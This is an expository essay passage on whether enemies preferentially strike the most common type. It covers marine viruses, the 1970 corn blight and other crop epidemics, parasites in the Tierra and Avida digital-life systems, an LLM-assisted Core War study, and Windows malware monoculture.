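The weakest step in the argument is inferring how many bacteria viruses kill from counts of viruses and bacteria. *Linking internal and external bacterial community control gives mechanistic framework* (2016) offers a kill-the-winner explanation of the ratio of viruses to bacteria. Predators mainly determine the number of bacteria, while viruses remove whatever growth the predators do not. The number of viruses therefore need not rise in proportion to the number of hosts. The five-type example has ten viruses per bacterium at a density of one million bacteria. When weaker grazing lets the bacterial total rise to two million, the resistant type accounts for the increase and the number of viruses stays at ten million. The ratio falls to five, even though the viruses kill as many cells as before and none of them is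 temperate.

Knowles and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They compared their counts with a 2014 version of kill the winner by Thingstad and others, in which slow-growing resistant strains become dominant at high densities, and agreed that it predicts a curve much like theirs. But that version also implies more resistance where microbes are dense, and in 66 samples of microbial DNA they found no significant increase in CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that stores fragments of viral genes. Species diversity also fell slightly as density rose, whereas they would have expected viral killing to increase it.

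Neither finding excludes the older theory. Besides using CRISPR, bacteria can resist phages by changing the surface proteins that phages attach to. In an experiment that Blazanin and Turner describe, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* relied mainly on surface changes when it grew alone and on CRISPR when other species were present. A count of CRISPR genes would miss the surface changes. The decline in species diversity was weak, with density accounting for 9% of the variation, and a measure of species diversity cannot show whether viruses maintain different strains within a species.

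Random error in the microbe counts also makes the fitted slope shallower than the true one. To reduce a true slope of 1 to 0.59, error would have to account for about two fifths of the variation in the logarithms of the counts. That is a lot of error, so it is very unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it does make the exact slope less certain.

The genetic evidence is more direct because it concerns temperate phages themselves, but less precise. For integrase, the enzyme that inserts a phage's genes into its host, the 90% confidence interval for the increase with density ran from 0.01 to 2.69, which barely excludes zero. Temperate phages can also switch to killing, so a gene for dormancy does not show what the phage was doing when the researchers collected it. To decide between the two accounts, researchers would need to measure how fast phages kill individual strains as those strains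 become more common.

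## Crop monocultures: corn, wheat and rice

When a phage destroys a strain of bacteria, other strains multiply on the nutrients left behind. Fungal disease also determines which crop varieties suffer, but a destroyed crop leaves the land empty until a farmer sows something else. The farmer's choice depends on which seed is for sale and what the mills will buy.

### One cytoplasm in most of the corn

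Most corn grown in the United States is hybrid. Seed companies produce it by planting two inbred lines next to each other so that one pollinates the other. A corn plant has male flowers in the tassel at its top and female flowers lower down, so the companies have to keep the mother plants from pollinating themselves. For decades they paid crews to pull off the tassels by hand. The Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, or T cytoplasm, discovered in the 1940s, meant they no longer had to pay for this work. The cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus. It contains the mitochondria, which have a few genes of their own that a plant inherits only from its mother. One mitochondrial gene in the T cytoplasm stops the plant from making viable pollen.

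All hybrids from such mothers share this gene, even if their other genes differ. Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85 to 90% of the corn grown in 1970 had the T cytoplasm. If all other corn counts as a single second type, the effective number of cytoplasms was 1.2 to 1.3. Farmers probably could not have learned this from a seed catalogue. *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* quotes Mooney, a critic of the seed industry, who wrote in 1979 that the many brand names had "disguised the fundamental genetic uniformity" of the companies' corn.

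Yellow leaf blight, a lesser disease, had already exposed the weakness. In Wisconsin fields where breeders were crossing lines, it badly damaged the mother plants, which had the T cytoplasm, but did little harm to the fathers. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025), Deane Arny and a colleague then planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. Only the lines with the T cytoplasm were susceptible, which showed that the cytoplasm was the cause.

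### The epidemic of 1970

Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, seldom did much damage in the United States before 1969. A new form of the fungus, race T, makes a toxin that is especially harmful to plants with the T cytoplasm. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, reports that race T was discovered in the Philippines in 1961 and first appeared in the Corn Belt in 1969.

The toxin is probably much older. *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery* (Condon, Elliott and colleagues, 2018) reports that the genes for it are present in ancestral species of the fungus. It also reports that a second fungus, which causes yellow leaf blight and whose toxin affects the same plants, appeared at about the same time. The spread of T corn therefore more likely gave fungi that could already make such toxins an enormous supply of susceptible plants than led a fungus to evolve a new toxin.

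Race T spread through Florida, Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi between late February and June 1970. Moist winds carried its spores north, and by late August it had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. Bauer attributes the epidemic to a susceptible crop, a virulent fungus and warm, damp weather, and argues that all three were necessary for it to become widespread. Drought held the disease back in the western Corn Belt. *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) compares each county's yield with the yield expected from earlier years, and finds heavy losses in the south-east but stable or higher yields in the north and west. Most of the corn in the spared counties almost certainly had the T cytoplasm too. The cytoplasm's large share made the crop vulnerable, but the weather determined where the damage occurred.

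Most accounts put the national loss at about 15%. The harvest was about 700 million bushels (15%) below the forecast of 4.8 billion, and the average yield was 71.7 bushels an acre, 14% below the 83.1 forecast in July. Both shortfalls include losses from drought, so they overstate the damage from the fungus. Bruns puts the cost at $1.0 billion. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) estimates the loss at about 16%, or about $8 billion in current terms.

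The epidemic meets the first two conditions for kill the winner, because the disease struck the most common type and largely spared the less common one. But the less common type, corn with normal cytoplasm, resisted race T because it lacked the gene that made plants sensitive to the toxin, not because it was rare. Farmers later planted it across most of the country, and it remained resistant. If rarity had protected it, it would have lost that protection as it became common.

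### What growers planted next

The seed industry had enough resistant and partly resistant seed for only about half of the 1971 crop, according to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*. Some farmers had to plant seed saved from the previous year's hybrids. Companies also sold new resistant hybrids without the usual lengthy testing and went back to paying for detasseling. North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* notes that the replacement hybrids did not perform as well as the T hybrids had. So farmers and seed companies gave up the better-performing, less expensive T hybrids because they had become too risky.

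Outside the deep South, growers planted 5 to 20% more normal-cytoplasm seed than the industry had expected, and a larger part of it went to the areas that the blight had hit hardest, such as Illinois and Indiana. Areas that had escaped kept more of their land in T corn. Even so, Bauer found that the worst infections in the 1971 Corn Belt were in areas with very little T corn, where the fungus had survived the winter. A type that has just become rare can thus still suffer from enemies that multiplied while it was common. In *Influence of Tillage, Planting Date, Inoculum Survival, and Mixed Populations on Epidemiology*, Sumner and Littrell tested whether ploughing in the infected remains of the 1970 crop in Georgia would reduce this carry-over. Where they had ploughed, T plants had fewer lesions until the end of May.

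Bauer credits the mild outcome in 1971 mainly to cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August. In late August less than 20% of the acreage in the test area had moderate or severe blight, and the national yield was the highest on record. By 1972 seed companies had completed a production cycle using the remedy, and Pataky reports that the average yield was 10% higher than ever before.

Normal cytoplasm took over most of the T cytoplasm's share, so one type still dominated. The wider question was whether the nuclear genes would become more varied. The National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972), written in response to the epidemic, urged breeders to diversify. The council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) reviewed the results. In 1969, hybrids made from six inbred lines covered 71% of the land planted to hybrid corn. By 1980, the six most popular lines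 accounted for 43%, according to Donald Duvick's survey of breeders.

Other researchers doubted that the crop had become as diverse as these figures suggest. Zuber found that the genetic base hardly changed between 1970 and 1975. Smith compared enzyme variants in 138 commercial hybrids sold in 1986 with those in hybrids from 1981 and found the same amount of diversity, although five years is a short period in plant breeding. Many hybrids with different names still came from a few closely related lines. The two sides were partly measuring different things, because the leading lines can lose share without much change in genetic diversity if their relatives replace them.

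In Duvick's survey, 64% of maize breeders said genetic vulnerability was not a serious problem, and only 5% said it was. Duvick concluded that they trusted themselves to produce resistant varieties before farmers suffered dramatic losses. The experience of 1970 to 1972 gave some support to that confidence, but it also reduced their incentive to pay for diversity in advance. Another fungus, southern corn rust, damaged late-planted corn in the lower Mississippi valley in 1972, 1973 and 1974. Futrell's *Puccinia polysora Epidemics on Maize Associated with Cropping Practice and Genetic Homogeneity* links these outbreaks partly to the crop's uniformity.

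Balint-Kurti and Pataky dispute the usual lesson that breeders made a catastrophic mistake. They see the epidemic as an unlucky side effect of a useful technology and praise the public research that ended it. The T gene's second effect was hard to predict before 1969. But breeders could have known that a fault in one gene would affect nearly the whole crop, even without predicting which fungus would arrive.

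### How a resistant variety loses its resistance

In 1970 the vulnerable trait was one that breeders had added to save labour. More often, a popular variety fails because the pathogen overcomes a gene that breeders added to resist it, in a cycle that plant pathologists call boom and bust. Farmers adopt a resistant variety because it stays healthy when others do not. As it covers more land, any mutant of the pathogen that can infect it has more plants to infect. The mutant multiplies, the variety fails, and breeders release another with a new gene. The failed variety still resists the old form of the pathogen, but that form is no longer the common one.

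A small model shows why the variety's share matters. Suppose that spores land at random and that the resistant variety covers a share $p$ of the land. The old race can grow only on the other $1-p$. A new race can grow on everything but reproduces less well by a fraction $c$. In each generation the new race gains on the old one by a factor of

$$\frac{1-c}{1-p},$$

so it spreads only if $p$ is greater than $c$. With an invented cost of 5%, and one spore of the new race for every million of the old, the resistance lasts as follows:

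| Resistant variety's share of land | New race's gain on the old per generation | Generations until the two races are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | never |
| 10% | 6% | 256 |
| 20% | 19% | 80 |
| 50% | 90% | 22 |
| 80% | 375% | 9 |

Since rust fungi have several generations in a season, a variety on half the land might last only a few years under these assumptions, while one on a tenth of the land could last decades. This is negative frequency dependence, because the fungus that attacks a variety spreads faster when the variety covers more of the land. The effect is also slow to reverse. If farmers stopped growing the variety once the two races were equally common, the new race would take about 135 generations to fall to a thousandth of the old one's numbers.

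The National Research Council describes several such cycles in Asian rice. The brown planthopper is an insect that feeds on rice and spreads viruses. The International Rice Research Institute released IR26 with one gene for resistance to it, then IR36 and IR42 with a second gene, then IR56 and IR60 with a third. Each release helped until a new form of the insect spread. The varieties had related genetic backgrounds, so each new leading variety differed little from the last in its other genes.

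Some resistance lasts much longer. In American wheat, combinations of several genes against stem rust have remained effective, with no widespread epidemic since the late 1950s. A fungus that stays in the soil may also take decades to spread beyond the field where it evolved. Boom and bust is most likely when resistance depends on one gene and the pathogen spreads easily.

Breeding a crop to resist one disease can make it susceptible to another. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* compares the corn epidemic with Victoria blight of oats, a disease caused by a related fungus. Breeders had introduced the gene *Pc-2* into oats to protect them from another disease, crown rust, but plants with the gene were susceptible to Victoria blight.

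### Leaf rust and the popularity of French wheat

In *Influence of cultivated landscape composition on variety resistance*, Papaïx and colleagues (2011) looked for the effect of popularity in wheat fields. They combined three large French datasets on wheat and leaf rust to see whether the mix of varieties across the country affected how well the most widely grown ones resisted rust in the field. They used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates several linked quantities together and carries the uncertainty in one into the estimates of the others.

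*La fréquence des variétés de blé dans le paysage cultivé*, by Papaïx, Du Cheyron and colleagues, reports that a wheat variety's frequency in the landscape influenced its observed resistance to rust, because the mix of varieties changed the rust population. Several types of rust could infect the same variety, but some were more aggressive on it than others, and the variety's resistance in the field depended on how common the aggressive types were. A variety can therefore gradually become less resistant even if no completely new race appears.

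This is more direct evidence than the corn epidemic that popularity harms a variety, because it covers many varieties rather than a single disaster. But it is still observational. A variety usually takes years to become popular, so rust has also had more time to adapt to the most common varieties. To separate the effect of share from that of age, researchers would need to compare varieties of the same age that cover different amounts of land.

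Variety names can also mislead, since two varieties may depend on the same resistance gene. In *Specific resistance to leaf rust expressed at the seedling stage*, Goyeau and Lannou exposed seedlings of 275 wheat varieties to 21 standard samples of rust and inferred the varieties' resistance genes from the reactions. The varieties they analysed covered at least two thirds of French wheat land from 1983 to 2007. A farmer who replaces one variety with another that depends on the same gene adds no new resistance to the rust.

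### Popular varieties that survive their diseases

Farmers sometimes keep planting a variety despite disease. Indian authorities took the wheat Sonalika off their recommended list because it was susceptible to leaf rust, but farmers kept planting it over vast areas. It ripened early, fitted between other crops, and had a grain colour that buyers liked. In 1983 it covered 30% of India's wheat land.

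American growers of pinto beans behaved similarly. M.W. Adams, a plant breeder, calculated how alike the beans in each state were and predicted that pinto beans were the most likely to have an epidemic. Within five growing seasons, rust struck Colorado and Wyoming, the two states he had ranked as most at risk, and yields in the region fell by 25 to 50% in 1981 and 1982. Growers in parts of the High Plains still planted susceptible varieties on 40% of their pinto land after another, lighter epidemic in 1987.

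In both cases the pathogen had concentrated on a common crop, but many growers still judged the variety worth its losses. The third condition for kill the winner is that the leader loses share, and this therefore depends on what users would give up by leaving. In the first section's two-type model, that is the leader's growth advantage $s$, which was evidently large for Sonalika.

In South Korea, new high-yielding rice varieties, of which Tong-il was the best known, covered about 76% of the country's rice land in 1978. In 1979, a cool season and an epidemic of the fungal disease rice blast damaged them more than the traditional varieties. By 1988 their share had fallen to 20%, and older types had regained the land. This is closer to kill the winner than the outcome in corn, but the cold contributed to the losses, and prices, tastes and policy could also have mattered over those nine years.

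### Mixed rice in Yunnan

If popular varieties are more prone to disease, planting several varieties together should reduce it. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu Youyong and colleagues, 2000) describes an unusually large test of this in Yunnan, a province in south-west China. Farmers planted mixtures in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 (about 800 hectares) and ten in 1999 (about 3,300 hectares). Small plots with only one variety served as controls.

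The mixtures combined glutinous rice, which sells at a high price but is very susceptible to blast, with hybrid rice that resists it. Farmers planted single rows of glutinous rice between groups of hybrid rows. Blast on the susceptible varieties was 94% less severe than in the control plots, and their yield was 89% higher. The yield increase applies only to the glutinous rice, which was the smaller part of the field. ECHO reports that the farmers had stopped using fungicides by the end of the experiment.

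Mixing varieties slows disease mainly because many spores land on resistant plants. If each infected plant in a field of susceptible rice infects five more before it dies, one infection leads to 125 new ones in the third round. If only one plant in ten is susceptible and spores land at random, each infected plant infects half a plant on average, and the third round produces about an eighth of an infection. The benefit is smaller in practice because spores tend to land close to where they started, often on the same plant. Planting the susceptible rice in single rows helps because most of each plant's neighbours are resistant.

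ECHO mentions that the glutinous plants were taller than the hybrids and so caught more light in a mixed field, which may have raised their yield regardless of disease. The trial also had no mixtures of equally susceptible varieties, so it does not show what mixing achieves when none of the varieties is strongly resistant.

The glutinous rice shows a susceptible type doing better when it is rare, which the corn epidemic does not show. Blast had attacked these traditional varieties for a long time, so they were not protected by being new to it. Their low share protected them only because spores that landed on their resistant neighbours were wasted, which would not happen if the same form of blast could infect both kinds of rice. Although the American chestnut was a genetically varied wild tree, chestnut blight almost wiped it out because nearly all the trees shared the same susceptibility.

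In a later Yunnan study, *Optimizing Cultivation Patterns for Rice Blast Control*, Fang, Zhou and colleagues varied the proportions of susceptible glutinous rice and resistant hybrid rice. They found that blast control improved as the share of hybrid rice rose, and recommended one glutinous plant for every 12 to 19 hybrid plants. Such a field has an effective number of varieties of only 1.1 to 1.2, slightly lower than the effective number of cytoplasms in American corn in 1970. The Yunnan field was safe because its dominant type was resistant, whereas the dominant corn cytoplasm in 1970 was susceptible. A measure of variety is therefore a poor guide to the risk of an epidemic without information about which types share a weakness.

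Zhu and colleagues found that some pairs of rice varieties did not control blast. In wheat, a 2018 meta-analysis by Borg and colleagues found that mixtures yielded 3.5% more on average than the same varieties grown separately, and 6.2% more where disease was severe. These gains are useful but far smaller than the headline figure from Yunnan, which came from a very susceptible rice in a place with a lot of blast.

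Mixtures also have to suit the people who harvest and buy the grain. Yunnan's farmers cut their rice by hand and could easily separate the two kinds. A combine harvester cannot separate them, and mills often insist on grain of a single type. According to PANNA, some wheat growers in the US Pacific Northwest mix varieties that they can harvest and sell together.

### From Gros Michel to Cavendish

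The banana trade is the clearest example of how demand for a uniform product can expose a crop to disease. In the first half of the twentieth century, exporters in Latin America relied on Gros Michel, the clone that Haldane used as his example. Panama disease, caused by a soil fungus, spread between plantations. The fungus can survive in the ground for decades, so growers could not simply replant. The large fruit companies moved to clean land until that became too expensive. Around the middle of the century, they switched to Cavendish bananas, which resisted the strain then in circulation.

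The disease had removed Gros Michel, the most successful type, from the export trade, but the trade became no more varied, because Cavendish came to supply almost all exported bananas. Companies had good reason to choose a single successor, since their ships, packing houses and ripening rooms worked best with fruit that behaved alike, and shoppers expected every banana to look and taste the same. Cavendish bruises more easily than Gros Michel, so companies began to pack it in boxes, and that investment gave them another reason to keep it.

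A different strain of the fungus, tropical race 4 (TR4), kills Cavendish. It caused severe losses in south-east Asia from the 1990s and reached Colombia in 2019. Gros Michel, the previously dominant variety, is also susceptible to TR4, so growers cannot return to it. One response is a Cavendish genetically modified to resist TR4, which Australian regulators approved in 2024. If growers adopt it widely, the same clone could remain dominant with one added defence. People in the tropics still grow many other kinds of banana for local use, largely because they like to cook and eat them.

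### When diversity follows an epidemic

Disease eventually led to more variety in pinto beans, but it took a public breeding programme. After the epidemic of 1981 and 1982, the US Department of Agriculture assigned a plant pathologist to work on bean rust. Researchers identified 70 races of the fungus and tested 1,118 bean samples for resistance. Latin American beans from an international research centre proved especially useful. Several varieties later shared the land planted with pintos, making the crop far more varied than in 1970.

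Crop variety can also increase for reasons unrelated to disease. The number of wheat varieties grown in the United States rose from 263 in 1969 to 429 in 1984, and the leading variety's share fell, as private breeders entered the market. Yet researchers traced the pedigrees of 400 American winter wheats to 74 ancestors, and most of the genetic material came from a few varieties that predate 1919. The private breeders had given farmers more varieties without adding a comparable number of independent lines.

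When a dominant variety fails, the available alternatives matter as much as the disease. Korean farmers still grew traditional rice on about a quarter of their rice land in 1978, so they could return to varieties they knew. American seed companies still had corn lines with normal cytoplasm but needed another season to produce enough seed. Banana exporters had one resistant clone that could survive the voyage and sell abroad in large quantities, and they all adopted it.

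## Parasites in populations of self-copying programs

In experiments with self-copying programs, nobody chooses what replaces a program that fails, whereas farmers, seed companies and buyers choose what replaces a failed crop variety. Short programs copy themselves into a computer's memory, with occasional errors, and those that reproduce faster fill more of it. Some errors produce parasites, which reproduce using other programs' code or processor time. Researchers can run the same population with and without its parasites, a comparison they cannot make in the sea or with the American corn crop.

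### How parasites arose in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built an early system of this kind, called Tierra. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he put one program, 80 instructions long, into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The program did nothing except copy itself. It ran on a virtual computer, simulated in software, so that its descendants could not escape as computer viruses. Random changes almost always break ordinary programs, so Ray also designed a machine language that tolerated them better. Once the memory was 80% full, with about 375 copies, a routine called the reaper began to delete programs, mostly the oldest and those that had made the most errors.

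The first program in Tierra measured its own length by searching for the patterns that marked its beginning and end, then ran a copying routine that had its own marker. One small mutation turns the routine's marker into the pattern for the end of the program. The mutated program measures itself as 45 instructions long, and its offspring cannot reproduce alone because they lack the copying routine. However, Tierra stops programs from overwriting each other but lets them run each other's code, so the offspring can use a neighbour's copying routine. These parasites have only about half as much to copy and can reproduce almost twice as fast as their hosts, according to Ray (1996), in *parasites*.

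A parasite can search only a limited distance for a host, usually 200 to 400 instructions. If the limit is 300 in each direction, a parasite can search 1% of the memory. With 300 hosts scattered at random, about 95% of parasites would have a host within reach, but with 30 hosts only 26% would. Parasites that find no host make errors, and the reaper deletes them. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles. Ray calls this density dependence, but the memory stays about 80% full, so density dependence is as hard to distinguish from frequency dependence here as in the model of marine bacteria.

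Ray also tested whether a parasite preserves variety. He switched off mutation and started with 20 types of host of different lengths, under conditions that favoured short programs. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest types remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite, 15 host types remained alongside the parasite. Ray compared this to the effect of a keystone predator.

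The result fits kill the winner but is weak evidence for it. Ray describes only one run of each kind and counts the surviving types without giving their shares of the population. The reason the parasite had this effect is also unclear. It can use the copying routine of many different hosts, and it does not directly harm the host whose code it runs. It harms other programs only by competing with them for memory. These rules do not obviously harm the shortest hosts most, so the parasite may have preserved variety without singling out the winner.

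### Immune hosts and captured parasites

When Tierra's programs could mutate, 79-instruction hosts that resisted the parasite appeared. Ray placed one parasite between two of them, and it reproduced a little before dying out, whereas the same parasite coexisted indefinitely with the original host. According to Ars Electronica, immune hosts make a parasite lose its record of its own size and location. The hosts also work without that record, so they have to measure themselves again before each copy, which takes extra processor time.

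Immune hosts sometimes dominated the memory for long periods. Parasites 51 instructions long occasionally overcame the immunity, though only one of the 15 versions that Ray tested against one immune host succeeded. The web page *immunity* describes hosts and parasites gaining the advantage in turn, much as rust fungi and resistant wheat do.

Some hosts, which Ray called hyper-parasites, went further and exploited their parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control of the parasite's processor and replaces its record of what to copy, so from then on the processor copies the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and took over the whole community, which became genetically much more uniform. Tierra's hyper-parasites gained directly from each attack, whereas the parasites in Haldane's cattle country helped the wild animals only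 by hurting their competitors more.

The uniform communities then evolved programs that could reproduce only when a similar program lay next to them in memory. This favoured common types, since a rare program of this kind would seldom have a suitable neighbour. But it also let programs only 27 instructions long settle between the neighbours and capture control as it passed from one to the other. So enemies in Tierra preserved variety in one experiment and led to uniformity in another, depending on what the hosts could evolve in response.

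*Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* (2024) suggests that digital and natural life share a limited set of possible interactions, because parasites, immunity and cooperation reappear in such systems. Ray is more careful in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, noting that he trained as an ecologist and that biologists from other specialties would probably notice other things, since "what we see is what we know".

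### Avida and the matching rule

Avida is a later system in which hosts and parasites are separate from the start. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that neither can evolve into the other, and that a host can carry only one parasite at a time. A host must perform at least one of nine logical functions on binary numbers to obtain the resource it needs to reproduce. A parasite can infect a host if they share at least one function, even if they compute it with entirely different code.

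An infection takes 80% of the host's processor time. The original host reproduced about every 63 updates, Avida's unit of time, so an infected one would need about 315. Hosts that perform more functions are exposed to more parasites. A parasite with four of the nine functions, chosen at random, could infect 44% of hosts that perform one function and 72% of hosts that perform two, so most hosts evolved to perform only one.

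Under this rule, a host benefits from performing a function that few parasites can perform, much as in Clarke's account of two hosts and their parasites. The BEACON Center compares this to a traffic jam in which the least-travelled detour is best, so drivers spread out over many detours.

*Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity* (Zaman, Devangam and Ofria) described an early test of how parasites affected the diversity of Avida's hosts. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) later reported a larger experiment, with 50 populations that had parasites and 50 that did not, each run for 500,000 updates. Every population had room for 14,400 hosts and began with one, which could perform only NOT, one of the two simplest functions. In the parasite runs, the researchers added 400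 parasites after 2,000 updates.

Avida records every program's ancestry, so the researchers could find the most recent common ancestor of all the hosts alive at the end. Without parasites, this ancestor typically appeared 70% of the way through the run, around update 350,000, and its descendants replaced all the other hosts. In the 38 runs where parasites survived, the ancestor typically appeared after only 3% of the run, or about 15,000 updates, so at least two separate lines of hosts survived together for almost the whole experiment.

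This is better evidence than Ray's single comparison, but it shows how long variety lasts, not how evenly the lineages share the population. If one lineage had 99% of the hosts and the other had 1%, their common ancestor could be just as old, but the effective number of lineages would be only 1.02.

### Parasites that still infect old hosts

Zaman and colleagues also measured the complexity of the hosts' functions by the minimum number of NAND operations each one requires, since NAND was the only logic operation available. NOT needs one, and the hardest function, EQU, which tests whether two inputs are equal, needs five. Hosts evolved EQU in 17 of the 50 runs with parasites and in none of the runs without them. Hosts received no extra reward for harder functions, so the advantage of these functions came from escaping infection.

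The researchers think hosts evolved harder functions such as EQU because parasites often evolved to perform four or five functions, including some that their current hosts had abandoned. A host that returned to an old function would meet parasites that could still infect it, so it had to find a new one, which was usually harder. A simple arms race does not explain this, since EQU gives no protection against parasites that can also perform it, and hosts could have alternated between two easy functions forever.

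They tested this explanation by changing what the parasites could do:

| Parasites in the run | Complexity of the hosts' functions |
|---|---|
| None | Lowest |
| One selected parasite against one selected host at a time | No clear difference from no parasites |
| A fixed mixture saved from halfway through an earlier run | Higher than with none |
| A changing mixture replayed from an earlier run | Higher than with none |
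| Evolving parasites, removed halfway | Higher than with none |
| Evolving parasites throughout | Highest |

The added complexity disappeared in the one-against-one test, which removed the variety of parasites. The fixed and replayed mixtures kept that variety but could not adapt to the hosts, and they had a smaller effect than evolving parasites. The replay result is harder to interpret because hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 of those runs, compared with 12 of the original 50, so part of the shortfall could come from hosts living without parasites. The fixed-mixture test is more convincing because parasites went extinct in only three of its 49 runs.

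The results also support Brisson's distinction between being rare and being new. A host that returns to an old function may be rare, but it remains vulnerable if generalist parasites can still infect it. A host with a new function is safe mainly because parasites have not yet evolved to match it. Hosts that had evolved with parasites were also better at finding such escapes. In their most common programs, mutations that swapped one function for another in a single step were more than ten times as frequent as in hosts that had evolved alone.

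Generalist parasites did not eliminate host diversity. Zaman (2014) found that Avida's infection networks were significantly more nested than random growth would produce. Jover's group described the same pattern for real phages, in which specialists and generalists can coexist if attacking many hosts carries a large enough disadvantage.

### Core War with a language model

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors try to crash each other in a shared memory, and the last one running wins. Unlike in Tierra, a program can overwrite its opponent's code. Ray thought Core War programs were unlikely to evolve, because random changes usually break them. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write the changes instead. Their method is named after the Red Queen hypothesis, the idea that organisms must keep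 adapting just to keep up with their enemies.

In a battle of $N$ warriors lasting $T$ steps, warrior $i$ scores

$$F_i = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \frac{N}{T}\,\frac{A_i(\tau)}{\sum_j A_j(\tau)},$$

where $A_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the warrior is still running at step $\tau$ and 0 if it is not. The survivors at each step divide the points equally. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the other scores 1.5. A warrior therefore gains by surviving and by eliminating its opponents early.

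Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or tie 96.3% of the human-written ones, but the average evolved warrior managed this against only 27.9%. Tactics developed against one opponent therefore transferred poorly to others, and kill-the-winner dynamics require this kind of specialization.

The researchers then started 96 runs from different human-written warriors. In each round, the language model and a selection procedure produced a new warrior to fight the previous winners, and the new winner joined the list of opponents. Over the rounds, the warriors became better at beating or tying with human-written warriors they had not faced before, and one of the best beat 80% of them. Specialisation was therefore partly a result of training against a single opponent, since warriors trained against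 many became more general.

Longer lists of opponents also reduced circular rivalries, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The number of these cycles fell by 77% when new warriors fought up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest. A warrior that meets only the latest winner can succeed with tactics that would lose to an older one. Making it fight the older winners too prevents this, much as Avida's generalist parasites prevented hosts from safely returning to old functions. A developer who hardens an AI model against every jailbreak collected so far would similarly be preparing it for old attacks as well as new ones.

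The warriors' results became more alike across the 96 runs, while their code remained as varied as before. The convergence was weak and did not appear in every run, and the fitted trend implied that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The researchers measured convergence by comparing scores against the same human opponents, so two warriors that beat the same opponents in different ways counted as alike. All the runs used the same language model, whose tendencies may have pushed the warriors in similar directions.

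The experiment cannot show whether these battles preserve variety within a population, because it has no population shares. Each run adds one winner at a time to a list, and old winners stay on it however often they lose. Some variety also comes from the selection procedure, MAP-Elites, which saves the best warrior for each combination of memory use and number of simultaneous processes. When the researchers removed MAP-Elites' separate categories, performance fell. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve together, which would be a closer test of kill the winner.

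### Patches, features and users

In Tierra and Avida, a new defence begins in one program and spreads only as that program's descendants multiply. In an Avida population of 14,400, the descendants of one resistant host would have to double about 14 times to fill the available space. The vulnerable type shrinks during that time, which gives other types a chance to grow. When a company updates every copy of its software at once, its rivals don't get that chance.

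Avida also makes it easy for a host to escape parasites. All nine functions earn the same resource, so a host can drop one that parasites attack and live on another, losing little except perhaps the extra processor time that a harder function needs. Software companies seldom have that option, because people choose a product for what it does. A company that removed a vulnerable feature might lose more users than it would have lost to the attacks. A product with many features may attract more users, but also more kinds of attack.

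These programs have no users who decide whether to keep them. An infected Avida host becomes a smaller share of the population because it reproduces more slowly, even if it does other things well. Software that users value could keep its share under attack, as Sonalika wheat did despite leaf rust.

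## Windows and its malware

In the early 2000s Microsoft Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers. It was the target of nearly all malware, meaning viruses, worms and other programs that damage or take over a computer without its owner's consent. Worms caused the most alarm because they spread from machine to machine without anyone opening a file. Code Red (2001) and Slammer (2003) broke into Microsoft's server software, and Blaster (2003) spread among Windows desktops. If attacks on a leader make room for its rivals, Windows should have lost users in these years to Apple's Macintosh and Linux, a free operating system.

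### The case against a software monoculture

Seven security specialists gave the best-known warning in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), arguing that Microsoft's dominance made the world's computers fragile. Organisations keep spare machines to protect themselves against random faults, but spares don't help if a worm can break them in the same way as the originals. The worms Nimda (2001) and Slammer spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same weaknesses. Patches, or repairs to existing software, often reached machines too late. Six months before Slammer appeared, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm used, but many machines still lacked it.

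Geer and colleagues also blamed the size of Windows. They estimated that it had four to six times as much code as its competitors and, assuming that complexity grows with the square of code size, 15 to 35 times as many flaws. The flaw estimate comes from a rule of thumb rather than a count, but if it is even partly right, attackers may have chosen Windows for its flaws as well as its popularity.

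Their main remedy was a rule that no operating system should run more than 50% of the computers in a government or critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to offer its Office programs on rival systems. The publisher was a trade association that had already urged regulators to act against Microsoft. Geer lost his job at @Stake, a security company that did business with Microsoft, though both companies denied that Microsoft was involved, according to eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*.

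Freedom to Tinker (2004) gives two reasons why a common product suffers more malware. Attackers prefer it, and infections spread faster among its users. The second effect would exist even if attackers chose their targets at random. Suppose a worm tries to spread from each infected computer to 20 others before the owner removes it. If 97% of computers run the vulnerable system, each infected computer infects about 19 others, and each of those can infect 19 more. If only 4% run it, each infects fewer than one other on average, and the worm dies out.

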